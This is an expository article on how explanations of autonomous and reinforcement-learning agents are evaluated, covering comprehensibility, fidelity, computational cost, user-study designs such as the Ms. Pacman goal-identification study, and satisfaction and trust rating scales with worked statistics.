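# Evaluating explanations of autonomous agents: comprehensibility and computational cost

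## Agents, explanations and the two criteria

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Examples include delivery robots, route planners, game-playing programs and language models that book flights or edit code. Many agents choose their actions with large neural networks, or by searching through more possibilities than a person could follow. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that explain an agent's behaviour to the people who build it, supervise it or work alongside it.

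An algorithm that explains an agent can fail because people understand the agent no better after reading the explanation, or because the explanation takes too much computation and time to be useful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes methods that explain an already trained agent on both grounds, saying that they often add heavy computation and that non-expert users find them inaccessible. These problems lead to the two criteria, comprehensibility and computational cost.

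A robot vacuum cleaner is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its *state* is the situation at one moment: where it stands, how much charge it has, which rooms it has finished. An *action* is a single choice, such as driving forward or returning to the dock. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that its designers use to mark good and bad results, say +1 for each patch of dirt and −50 for running flat in the middle of the floor. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. In reinforcement learning the agent finds its policy by trial and error, and what it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

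G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty of −50 a hundred steps ahead is worth about −18 now, which outweighs the reward for cleaning a dozen patches of dirt. The robot therefore drives past visible dirt to reach its dock and avoid a flat battery, an event that never happens if the policy works.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier's label can be explained using only features of the photograph. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how agents differ. An agent's states are connected in time, since it reaches each one only through earlier choices. The causes of a decision can lie in the past or the future. A decision may also depend on goals, plans or a preference between objectives, as well as on features of the input.

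In a small grid world used as an example, an agent must fetch a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are covered in ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, it would be reasonable to answer that it picked up the blue key earlier, that it is heading for the blue lock, or that it prefers speed to safety and accepts the risk of the ice. Highlighting parts of the current position would convey none of these reasons.

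Agents built on language models have the same difficulty over longer runs. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared feature attributions, which score how much each input influenced an output, with checks on the full log of an agent's run. The attributions gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task (a rank correlation of 0.86). On agent tasks, they showed which broad kinds of behaviour went with success but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a failed run. The log checks could, and they showed that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model did the checking, and the figure is a correlation, but it points to a kind of fault that only a record of many steps can reveal. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) adds that the cause of a behaviour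 often lies far back in the run, and that many unsafe behaviours have no single trigger.

### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation covers one decision in one state, such as why the robot turned left just now. A *global* explanation covers how the agent behaves in general. Most research addresses one or the other. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that the focus on policies and single actions comes from research on classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain.

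A *contrastive* explanation answers "why did you do X instead of F?", where F, the *foil*, is the alternative the questioner had in mind. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a barn that burns down. Saying that the barn had oxygen in it is true but useless, because the neighbouring buildings had oxygen too. Saying that someone threw a lit cigarette into the hay identifies a difference between the barn and its neighbours. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports that people generally want contrastive explanations and expect a selection of causes, seldom the complete set. It also reports that explainers take account of what the listener already believes.

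The foil also affects how much computation an explanation needs. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, since the explainer need only find what differs between the two cases. This does not always reduce computation, because some methods for agents simulate both the chosen course and the foil for a number of steps, which itself takes computation.

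Five families of method come up repeatedly. Goal-based methods give a belief or an aim as the reason for an action. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opened the window because he wanted to see who was outside. Saliency maps mark the parts of an agent's input, usually a picture, that most affect its decision. Shapley values credit each input feature with its average contribution to the decision across all subsets of the other features. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes explanations for planners, which use an explicit model of the world to search for a series of steps. These explanations correct the differences between the robot's model and what the user believes that model to be. Finally, language models can write prose explanations of their own decisions or another system's.

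### Comprehensibility, fidelity and plausibility

The "quality" of an explanation can mean three things. *Comprehensibility* is how well the explanation lets its reader understand the agent, as shown by what the reader can then do, such as predict the agent's next move. *Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what actually drove the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers often confuse fidelity with plausibility, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

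Suppose the vacuum cleaner returns to its dock every evening with the battery half full because of a flaw in what it learned. During training, low charge happened to coincide with dusk, and the network learned to react to dim light.

| Explanation offered | Plausible? | Faithful? | Comprehensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery was getting low." | Yes | No | No: the reader expects a fully charged robot to work through the evening |
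| A printout of every number in the network | Hardly | Yes | No: the reader can predict nothing from it |
| "It docks when the room gets dark, whatever the charge." | Less so, it sounds odd | Yes | Yes |

An explanation can also help its reader without being faithful, so an improvement in people's performance doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that justifies its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflects how the system reached its answer.

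Existing methods carry the same risks. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, caution against systems that learn to explain an agent from human-written explanations of actions, because the resulting text reflects how a person would have decided. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that readers often find language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong. They add that a faithful explanation may be too technical for anyone to act on. Plausible explanations are not always comprehensible either. Sado and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that users thought good were not the ones that helped them predict the system's behavior.

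Fidelity is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what drove an agent's decision. Researchers often measure agreement instead. If the explanation is itself a simplified policy, such as a small decision tree, they run it beside the original and count how often the two choose the same action. *xSRL* (2024), a method that summarises an agent as a graph, reached an action fidelity of 63.4% for one agent, and 42.8% when an adversary interfered with that agent. Agreement is evidence about reasoning only under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The vacuum cleaner is a counterexample, because a rule based on battery level and a rule based on darkness choose the same actions on days when the battery runs low at dusk.

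*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring fidelity as an open problem and notes that the available substitutes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Asking people does not solve the problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They recommend judging fidelity by degree rather than yes or no, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something.

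### Four costs

*One-off cost* is the computing that a method needs before it can explain anything, typically to train an explanation model. *Per-explanation cost* is the computing that each explanation then takes. Spending more on the first to save on the second is *amortisation*, and whether it pays depends on how many explanations people will want. The break-even number is

n = (one-off cost) ÷ (per-explanation cost of the slow method − per-explanation cost of the fast one).

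Run times in *Don't be fooled* (2023) show how much this can vary. SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values separately for each case, took 6,389 minutes to explain 2,500 retinal photographs, or about two and a half minutes each. FastSHAP, a network trained to produce the estimates directly, took 3,597 minutes to train and then explained the whole set in 40 seconds. Its total time, including training, fell below SHAP's after roughly 1,400 images. SHAP was faster on a set of 3,063 hospital records, finishing in 1,343 minutes while FastSHAP needed 2,039 minutes for training alone. FastSHAP would have broken even at around 4,650 records. For another trained explainer, *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports break-even points from about 530 to 51,760 explanations, depending on the settings and the method used for comparison.

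These figures all come from classifiers. Explaining agents can take more computation for two reasons. First, agents make many decisions. At two and a half minutes each, local explanations for a run of 1,000 steps would take more than 40 hours. Second, some agents keep learning after release. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) warns that long training times can rule out amortised methods for a system that learns continually, because training that was meant to happen once has to be repeated after every substantial change to the policy.

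*Latency* is the delay between a question, or a decision, and its explanation. It is related to the amount of computation but distinct from it. Ten machines working in parallel may shorten the delay without reducing the total computation, and a program can prepare some explanations overnight, before anyone asks. The acceptable delay depends on the situation. An engineer investigating yesterday's collision can easily wait two and a half minutes, but that is far too long for someone deciding whether to press the stop button.

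Finally, explanations take the reader's time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest timing participants as a rough measure of mental effort, but warn that it is very noisy. They also note that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so an investigator who works from local explanations may have hundreds to read. Reading a thousand at twenty seconds each would take about five and a half hours, however quickly the computer produced them.

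### How researchers test explanations

Explanations can be evaluated with or without human participants. Studies with people give participants an explanation and record what they do or say. Purely computational evaluations calculate a score, such as agreement with the agent's actions. Sources define "objective" differently, which causes some confusion. Gyevnar and Towers use it for what participants do, such as predicting an action correctly, and "subjective" for what they report, such as a satisfaction rating. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls an assessment objective when it involves no human feedback.

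Researchers evaluate explanations mostly with computational scores. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 56% claimed to test fidelity, while 11% included a user study. In a much larger search, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that a far lower share had validated explainability with humans. They also cite smaller counts by Nauta and colleagues and by Wells and Bednarz.

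| Survey | Papers | Share that tested people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainable AI, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Saulières | 238 on reinforcement-learning agents | 23% |
| Milani and colleagues | 49 on reinforcement-learning agents | 24% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement-learning agents | 32% |

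The 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues considered only papers with a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, so they missed studies described only in the body. They note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to read the papers (its reading matched theirs in 22 of 25 spot checks) and left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For agents in particular, about one paper in four is the better estimate. Both of the larger counts came to about that share, although their samples probably overlap.

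A user study doesn't guarantee a good test either. Of the 128 user studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many compared the explanation with an obviously defective rival, or asked little more than whether it seemed explainable. Milani and colleagues object that such questions measure whether people *believe* an explanation is useful, not whether it actually is.

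Practice outside published papers looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run a user study, and eight had either not checked fidelity or assumed it. The most common check, used by 15, was to compare the explanation with what experts already knew. This check favours explanations that experts find plausible, so the vacuum cleaner's explanation about its battery would have passed.

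## Testing whether users can predict an agent or identify its goal

Objective tests of comprehensibility are based on the idea that someone who understands an agent can answer questions about it that a stranger would get wrong. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them something about the agent and mark the answers. Gyevnar and Towers divide the main kinds of question into those suited to debugging, where a developer checks an agent before release or investigates a fault afterwards, and those suited to teaming, where a person works alongside the agent or supervises it. Their running example is a small game world of farmers, soldiers and skeletons, in which the agent controls a soldier whose job is to protect the farmers.

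### Predicting the next action

The participant sees one state of the game with an explanation and chooses the soldier's next action from north, south, east, west and attack. The researcher runs the policy on the same state and counts how often the participant's choice matches the policy's. In harder versions, the participant predicts the next several actions, or the action the policy ranks lowest. The test works for almost any agent because it needs only a set of states and a record of what the policy does in each.

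Participants can score well by guessing if some actions are more common than others. If the soldier walks north in 60% of the sampled states, a participant who answers "north" every time scores 60% without understanding the agent. With five equally common actions, guessing would score about 20%. The options offered also affect the score. If an agent has hundreds of possible actions, or a continuous one such as a steering angle, the researcher has to select which options to offer, and implausible wrong options make the test easier.

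In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) asked 124 participants to predict an agent's next action in a simplified strategy game, choosing from all the actions available to it. Four groups saw either saliency maps, bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the group with both described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. In some situations, though, that group was the worst at predicting the next action, so a better general description of an agent doesn't guarantee better predictions of single moves.

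An explanation can also give the answer away. A participant who reads "The soldier is moving north to protect the farmer" doesn't have to work out what the soldier is doing or why. Researchers can exclude such explanations, though users may well want them, or they can mask the answer. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) masked the answer in a study of a robot that talks to two people at once. Their 20 participants watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke, and read an explanation with the robot's choice blanked out. They then predicted whether the robot would address one person or the group, and with what kind of remark.

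They did no better than on clips with no explanation, although they preferred one of the two styles of explanation (45 choices to 23, out of 80). Nigro and colleagues suggest that several remarks were often plausible at once, which would limit anyone's score. With so few people and only four clips in each part of the test, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

Even a perfect score on a prediction test covers only a very short stretch of behaviour. The owner of the vacuum cleaner that docks at dusk could predict every turn it takes to the dock without knowing why it goes there.

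### Identifying goals and sub-goals

In a goal test, participants identify what an agent is trying to achieve over the whole run. Researchers write several reward functions for the same environment and train a separate agent on each. They show the participant a state and an explanation from one of these agents, then ask which goal the agent is pursuing, such as protecting the farmers, only killing skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. The score is the share of correct choices. The correct answer is known because the researchers chose each agent's reward function.

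Goal-identification tests take more preparation than next-action tests because researchers must train a separate agent for every goal on the list. The difficulty depends heavily on which goals they include. For example, a soldier who protects farmers will often behave like one who hunts skeletons, while one who seeks death stands out. Researchers exclude explanations that state the goal because they would give away the answer, just as they exclude explanations that name the action from next-action tests.

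A sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, lies between the next action and the final goal and covers the next handful of actions. Sub-goals are probably closest to what a developer wants to know during debugging, but an explanation can mention the next action or the final goal without revealing them. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers have to label states by hand, and the score then measures agreement with the labeller.

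### Asking what would change the agent's action

Counterfactual questions reverse the prediction task by asking the participant to find a change to the state that would make the agent act differently or take a particular action. Participants may pick from a list (remove the nearest skeleton, move the farmer three tiles closer) or edit the state themselves in an interactive version of the game. The researcher then runs the policy on the edited state to see whether the action changes. If the question asks for the smallest such change, marking takes a lot of work because the researcher must also show that no smaller change would work.

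These questions can expose a plausible but false explanation that next-action questions would miss. For example, if participants are asked what the vacuum cleaner would do with a low battery in a bright room, only those who know that it reacts to darkness will answer correctly. Counterfactual explanations again give away the answer, because they state the kind of change the participant is supposed to find.

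Prediction tests can also be run on language models, using explanations the models give in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700.

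### Team performance and time taken

When a person and an agent work as a team, the simplest measure is the team's performance. Gyevnar and Towers distinguish teams in which the person oversees the agent, the agent assists the person, or the two work side by side. They cite an experiment by Puri and colleagues that measured how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of an agent's explanations. Researchers can also count conflicts, which occur when the partners attempt the same job, block each other's path or miscommunicate. These counts measure more directly what an explanation might improve, but they are harder to collect because someone must define a conflict for each environment.

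It can be hard to judge an explanation by a team's score, because good players succeed without one. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with an agent. The agent told some players what it was about to do. Those players averaged 114 points, while players with a silent agent averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The participants were experienced gamers, who may have worked out the best strategy for themselves. With so few participants, the study could also reliably detect only large effects.

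The players who heard or read explanations did improve faster, by 9.3 points a session against 4.6, though this difference wasn't significant either. If the scores are averages over the four sessions, a linear trend puts these players at about 100 points in the first session and 128 in the last, and the other players at about 118 and 132. The faster improvement would then mostly reflect a lower start, since the players with explanations still finished slightly behind.

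It is easy to record how long users take in any of these tests. In teaming, finishing faster at the same quality is a benefit in itself. In a prediction test, time is harder to interpret, because a user who answers quickly may have understood at once or given up.

### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out a goal test on several methods at once. Ms. Pacman is an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained one agent on each of four goals:

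- *Eat Dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts*: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- *Lose a Life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, which rewards a quick death.

The last of the four goals was included to test whether people can recognise a goal that no sensible player would have. Each of 100 participants, recruited online, then answered four questions about each of four types of explanation. The first type was a short video of the agent playing from a similar position during its training. The second was a reward forecast, with a chart and text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The third was a description of the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map of the screen for that action. Twenty game positions, each explained for all four goals, gave 80 questions per type. Five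 people answered each question, giving 400 answers per type.

Answers were correct 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with the reward forecasts, 28.7% with the next-action descriptions and 22.5% with the saliency maps. Picking one of four goals at random would be correct 25% of the time.

To see which of these results could be luck, suppose that every participant guessed. Each answer is then correct with probability 0.25, and the standard error (the typical distance between the observed percentage and the true one) for 400 independent answers is

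√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0217, or about 2.2 percentage points.

About 95% of such guessing experiments would produce scores between 20.8% and 29.2%. The scores for next-action descriptions and saliency maps fall inside that range, while those for reward forecasts and videos are well outside it.

Raw percentages also make weak results look respectable, since 25% comes free. A common correction subtracts the chance level and rescales, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100%:

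corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

The correction also lets readers compare tests with different numbers of options. A score of 53% is well above chance with four options (25%) but only slightly above chance with two (50%). The table shows both calculations for the results of Towers and colleagues, along with two columns on what participants believed.

| Explanation | Correct | Standard errors from chance | Corrected for chance | Correct when "confident" or "very confident" | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
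|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar position | 53.0% | +12.9 | 37% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | +4.6 | 13% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | +1.7 | 5% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | −1.2 | −3% | 24% | 3.23 |

### Why the simple standard error is too small

The formula treats the 400 answers as independent, but they came from 100 people who answered four questions each. One person's answers tend to be right or wrong together, depending on how well that person understands the videos. A fourth answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new.

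In the published counts for the videos, nine people got none of their four questions right, 33 got three and 11 got all four. There were 213 correct answers in total, so 24 of the other 47 people must have got one right and 23 two. The variance of these scores is about 1.37, but it would be about 1.00 if each person's answers were independent and accuracy were the same. This raises the standard error of the 53% from 2.5 points to 2.9. For the reward forecasts, the counts imply little or no such increase.

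In the worst case, each person's four answers would be either all right or all wrong. The 400 answers would then carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error at chance would double to 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy would still be 6.5 standard errors above chance with the videos and 2.3 with the reward forecasts, so both results would hold. With the next-action descriptions, which weren't clearly better than guessing to begin with, accuracy would be less than one standard error above chance.

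Five participants answered each question, so one misleading position affects five answers. There was also only one trained agent per goal, so recruiting more participants would not show whether a second agent trained on the same goal would be as easy to recognise.

### Results for single goals

The average accuracy for the reward forecasts was raised mainly by *Lose a Life*, where accuracy was 50.5%. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs without understanding anything else on the chart. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 29.7%. With 300 answers, the standard error at chance is 2.5 points, so this is 1.9 standard errors above guessing, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Survive* should in principle have been recognisable too, because an agent that expects to live expects the same half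 point at every step. But to notice this, participants had to connect the pattern on the chart with the researchers' definition of the reward.

Participants who read the next-action descriptions also did well on one goal, identifying *Survive* correctly 46.5% of the time. This was partly because they favored that answer. They chose "Survive" 144 times out of 400 (36%), although it was correct for only a quarter of the questions. Someone who gave that answer at random 36% of the time would get 36% of the *Survive* questions right, so the preference alone can explain about half of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the four goals. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged 22.8%. The preference distorts overall accuracy less because all four goals came up equally often, so extra correct guesses on one goal are offset by fewer on the others.

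Even with the videos, participants had trouble telling some goals apart. Accuracy was 69.3% for *Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts* but 40.5% for *Eat Dots*. An agent pursuing energy pills also eats many dots on the way, and participants mistook *Eat Dots* for the energy-pill goal slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants most often mistook *Eat Dots* and *Survive* for the energy-pill goal, the energy-pill goal for *Survive*, and *Lose a Life* for *Eat Dots*. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people and networks attend to. To infer a goal from a map, a person has to assume that the network attends to the same things as a human player with that goal. If that assumption is false, people who reason alike will reach the same wrong answer. Saliency maps also leave out direction,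 so a highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is chasing it or running away from it.

The evidence that people were consistently misled is weaker than it looks, however. If everybody had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The best evidence is that 37 out of 100 answers mistook the *Lose a Life* agent for *Eat Dots*, nearly three standard errors more than expected from guessing. This gives some reason to suspect that people systematically misread this one agent.

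### Confidence, reported understanding and accuracy

After every answer, participants rated their confidence in it. For the videos, confidence somewhat predicted accuracy, which rose from 31% when participants felt unconfident to 60% when they felt very confident, excluding the five answers in the lowest category. For the other methods, confidence barely predicted accuracy. With next-action descriptions, for example, participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only 28% of these confident answers were right.

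Towers and colleagues also claim that, for next-action descriptions, accuracy fell as confidence rose, but their figures support only a weaker claim. Accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 29.7% across the three middle confidence levels. The apparent decline comes from the two ends of the scale, which had 9 and 48 answers.

Participants also gave each method overall ratings for their confidence, how easily it let them identify goals and how well they understood it. These ratings favoured the videos, but they did not rank the other methods in order of accuracy. The reward forecasts came second in accuracy and last on all three ratings. The next-action descriptions scored 3.50 for understanding, almost level with the videos at 3.56, although accuracy with the videos was 24 points higher. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, which may be what participants were rating,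 but it gives little indication of why the agent would want to go left.

Answer times would not have identified the best method either. For three of the four methods, right and wrong answers took about equally long. With next-action descriptions, correct answers took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), perhaps because participants who answered correctly stopped to imagine how the action might serve each goal, but the difference would not be significant after correcting for the four tests. Across participants, total time explained about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Individual scores ranged from one to nine correct answers out of 16.

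Towers and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after its opening questions. The agents also sometimes made moves that were poor for their own goal, and an accurate explanation of such a move may well suggest the wrong goal.

### What the control group should see

A score of 25% is the right baseline for someone who sees only a game position, because every position appeared with all four goals and so contained no clue to the answer. But the videos also showed the agent playing. People who watched an arbitrary clip of the same agent, not chosen to match the current position, might have identified the goal just as often. The study had no such group, so its results don't separate the value of the explanation from the value of watching the agent for a few seconds.

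Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation group in every study. For agents, this control group has to watch the same behaviour for the same length of time, on the same screen, and answer the same questions, so that the groups differ only in whether they get the explanation. Several recent studies show how easily other differences arise.

Some studies compare each participant's predictions before and after an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) condensed a policy into a decision tree and had a language model turn the relevant branch into prose. Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately after reading the explanation. This design controls for differences between people, but a second attempt may improve predictions by itself. A control group that predicted twice without an explanation would measure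 that effect.

In other studies the groups had different tools. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) asked eight experts to predict what would happen next in a strategy game. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with cause-and-effect diagrams and 4 out of 8 in the control condition. The control condition supplied Shapley values instead of diagrams and, unlike the other condition, let the experts browse earlier states. The sample is tiny, and the researchers call the study exploratory, but even a large sample couldn't have shown which of these differences mattered. The interface can also affect the comparison. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the rest of the screen blurred whenever the agent offered an explanation, so the group without explanations had a noticeably different experience. The researchers suspect that this obscured the comparison.

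A study can compare explanations with a placebo, which looks like an explanation and takes time to read but contains nothing useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people practised a task with an agent's help and then took a test. The average error was 2.52 with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebos. Useful explanations therefore reduced the error by 0.53 compared with placebos, but by only 0.35 compared with no explanation. The placebo comparison isolates the effect of an explanation's content, while the comparison with no explanation shows whether users are better off having one. A study that has the resources for three groups should make both comparisons.

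*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) came close to using the ideal control. Its system makes a car's planner base its choice of route on a few named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and displays them. In an online experiment, 99 people watched the same clips of driving in Las Vegas. The display showed the concepts to 51 of them and the car's speed and steering to the other 48, so that both groups had something to read. After each clip, the screen went blank and participants answered six questions, each with two possible answers. Four were about what the system had detected, one was about why the car was behaving as it did, and one was about what it would do if the situation were different.

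In clips where the car did something surprising, such as braking for a vehicle that wasn't there, the group with explanations did better on all three kinds of question, by 1.29, 1.00 and 0.61 standard deviations respectively. The 0.61 difference is the most informative because participants had to work out for themselves what the car would do in a changed situation, whereas the display partly supplied the answers to the other questions. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 means that the average person with explanations outscored about 73% of the control group.

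For safety, a human drove the car in the clips while the planner ran in the background, and the researchers selected stretches where the human drove as the planner would have. For unsurprising clips, Kenny and colleagues found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests, and concluded that the explanations did no harm there. However, the group with explanations scored 0.51 standard deviations lower on the question of why the car was behaving as it did. With groups of this size, this difference is about 2.5 standard errors below zero before the correction, so the explanations may have made ordinary driving harder to understand.

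## Ratings of satisfaction, understanding and trust

Researchers can ask people to rate an explanation instead of testing them. Ratings are quick to collect and need no answer key, but in the Ms. Pacman study people's ratings of their own understanding did not correspond to their accuracy. Whether that is typical depends on what the scales measure and how closely ratings match performance in other experiments.

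### The satisfaction and trust scales

Most scales consist of *Likert items*, statements that participants rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researcher converts the ratings to numbers, reverses those for negatively worded statements, and adds them up. Many studies adapt the scales for explanations that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. An updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), has seven satisfaction items. Users rate whether they know how the system works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it shows them how to use the system and how accurate the system is.

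The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has eight items, most of them adapted from older scales for automated systems, on topics such as confidence, predictability and wariness. In one item, users rate whether the tool works very quickly, so a long delay could lower the trust score of an agent that gives good advice. In another, they rate whether they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If an agent is right 70% of the time, a well-informed user should disagree, and will appear less trusting than someone who overestimates the agent.

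These scales can establish how people feel about an explanation and how far they say they would rely on the system, but not whether they have understood the explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* itself warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed, and that they overestimate how well they understand complex systems until asked to explain them. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings fell after they took a test of their understanding.

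### Consistency and validity

Researchers usually report *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how strongly the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. For k items with an average correlation r between pairs, its standardised form is

α = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their satisfaction scale, the value that seven items with an average correlation of 0.47 would give. Values above 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so 30 items with an average correlation of only 0.2 would reach 0.88. A high alpha shows only that the items measure something in common, which could be how clever an explanation sounded rather than how satisfying it was.

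There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it should. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and found moderate agreement. Then eight students and junior researchers rated good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and deliberately bad ones that were sparse and partly wrong. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that still missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.08). Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but they did not test whether it can rank two competent explanations, which most studies need it to do.

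### Between-subjects and within-subjects designs

In a *between-subjects* study, each participant sees one type of explanation. Seeing one type therefore can't affect how they rate another, but some people give high marks to everything, which adds noise. In a *within-subjects* study, each participant sees every type, so such habits largely cancel out and participants can say which type they prefer. However, practice or fatigue can affect their responses to whichever type comes last.

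Having the same people rate both explanations can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 30 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 30), or about 0.31. If 30 people rate both explanations and their two ratings correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.2 × √(2 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or about 0.17. The second study would usually detect a half-point difference, which the first would probably miss.

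### A comparison of seven types of explanation

The largest early comparison was a between-subjects study by Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, with 286 people recruited online. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as what they would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. It was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and any explanation it gave supported the wrong answer. Seven groups saw different types of explanation and an eighth saw none. All participants then completed a 30-item questionnaire on how understandable and usable the explanations were. Scores could range from 30 to 210, with 120 as neutral.

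| Explanation | What it showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer, and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 |
| Case-based | Three similar scenarios with their answers | 172 |
| Sentence | The most relevant feature, in words | 170 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Expert vote | The share of experts who chose an answer, in words | 166 |
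| Decision tree | A flow chart of three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | | 158 |
| Confidence scores | A probability for each answer | 145 |

Participants rated confidence scores significantly lower than all six other types of explanation. Counterfactuals were the only type they rated significantly higher than no explanation, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Expert votes conveyed much the same kind of information as confidence scores but got ratings 21 points higher, which suggests that confidence scores got low ratings partly because they were presented as a table of numbers.

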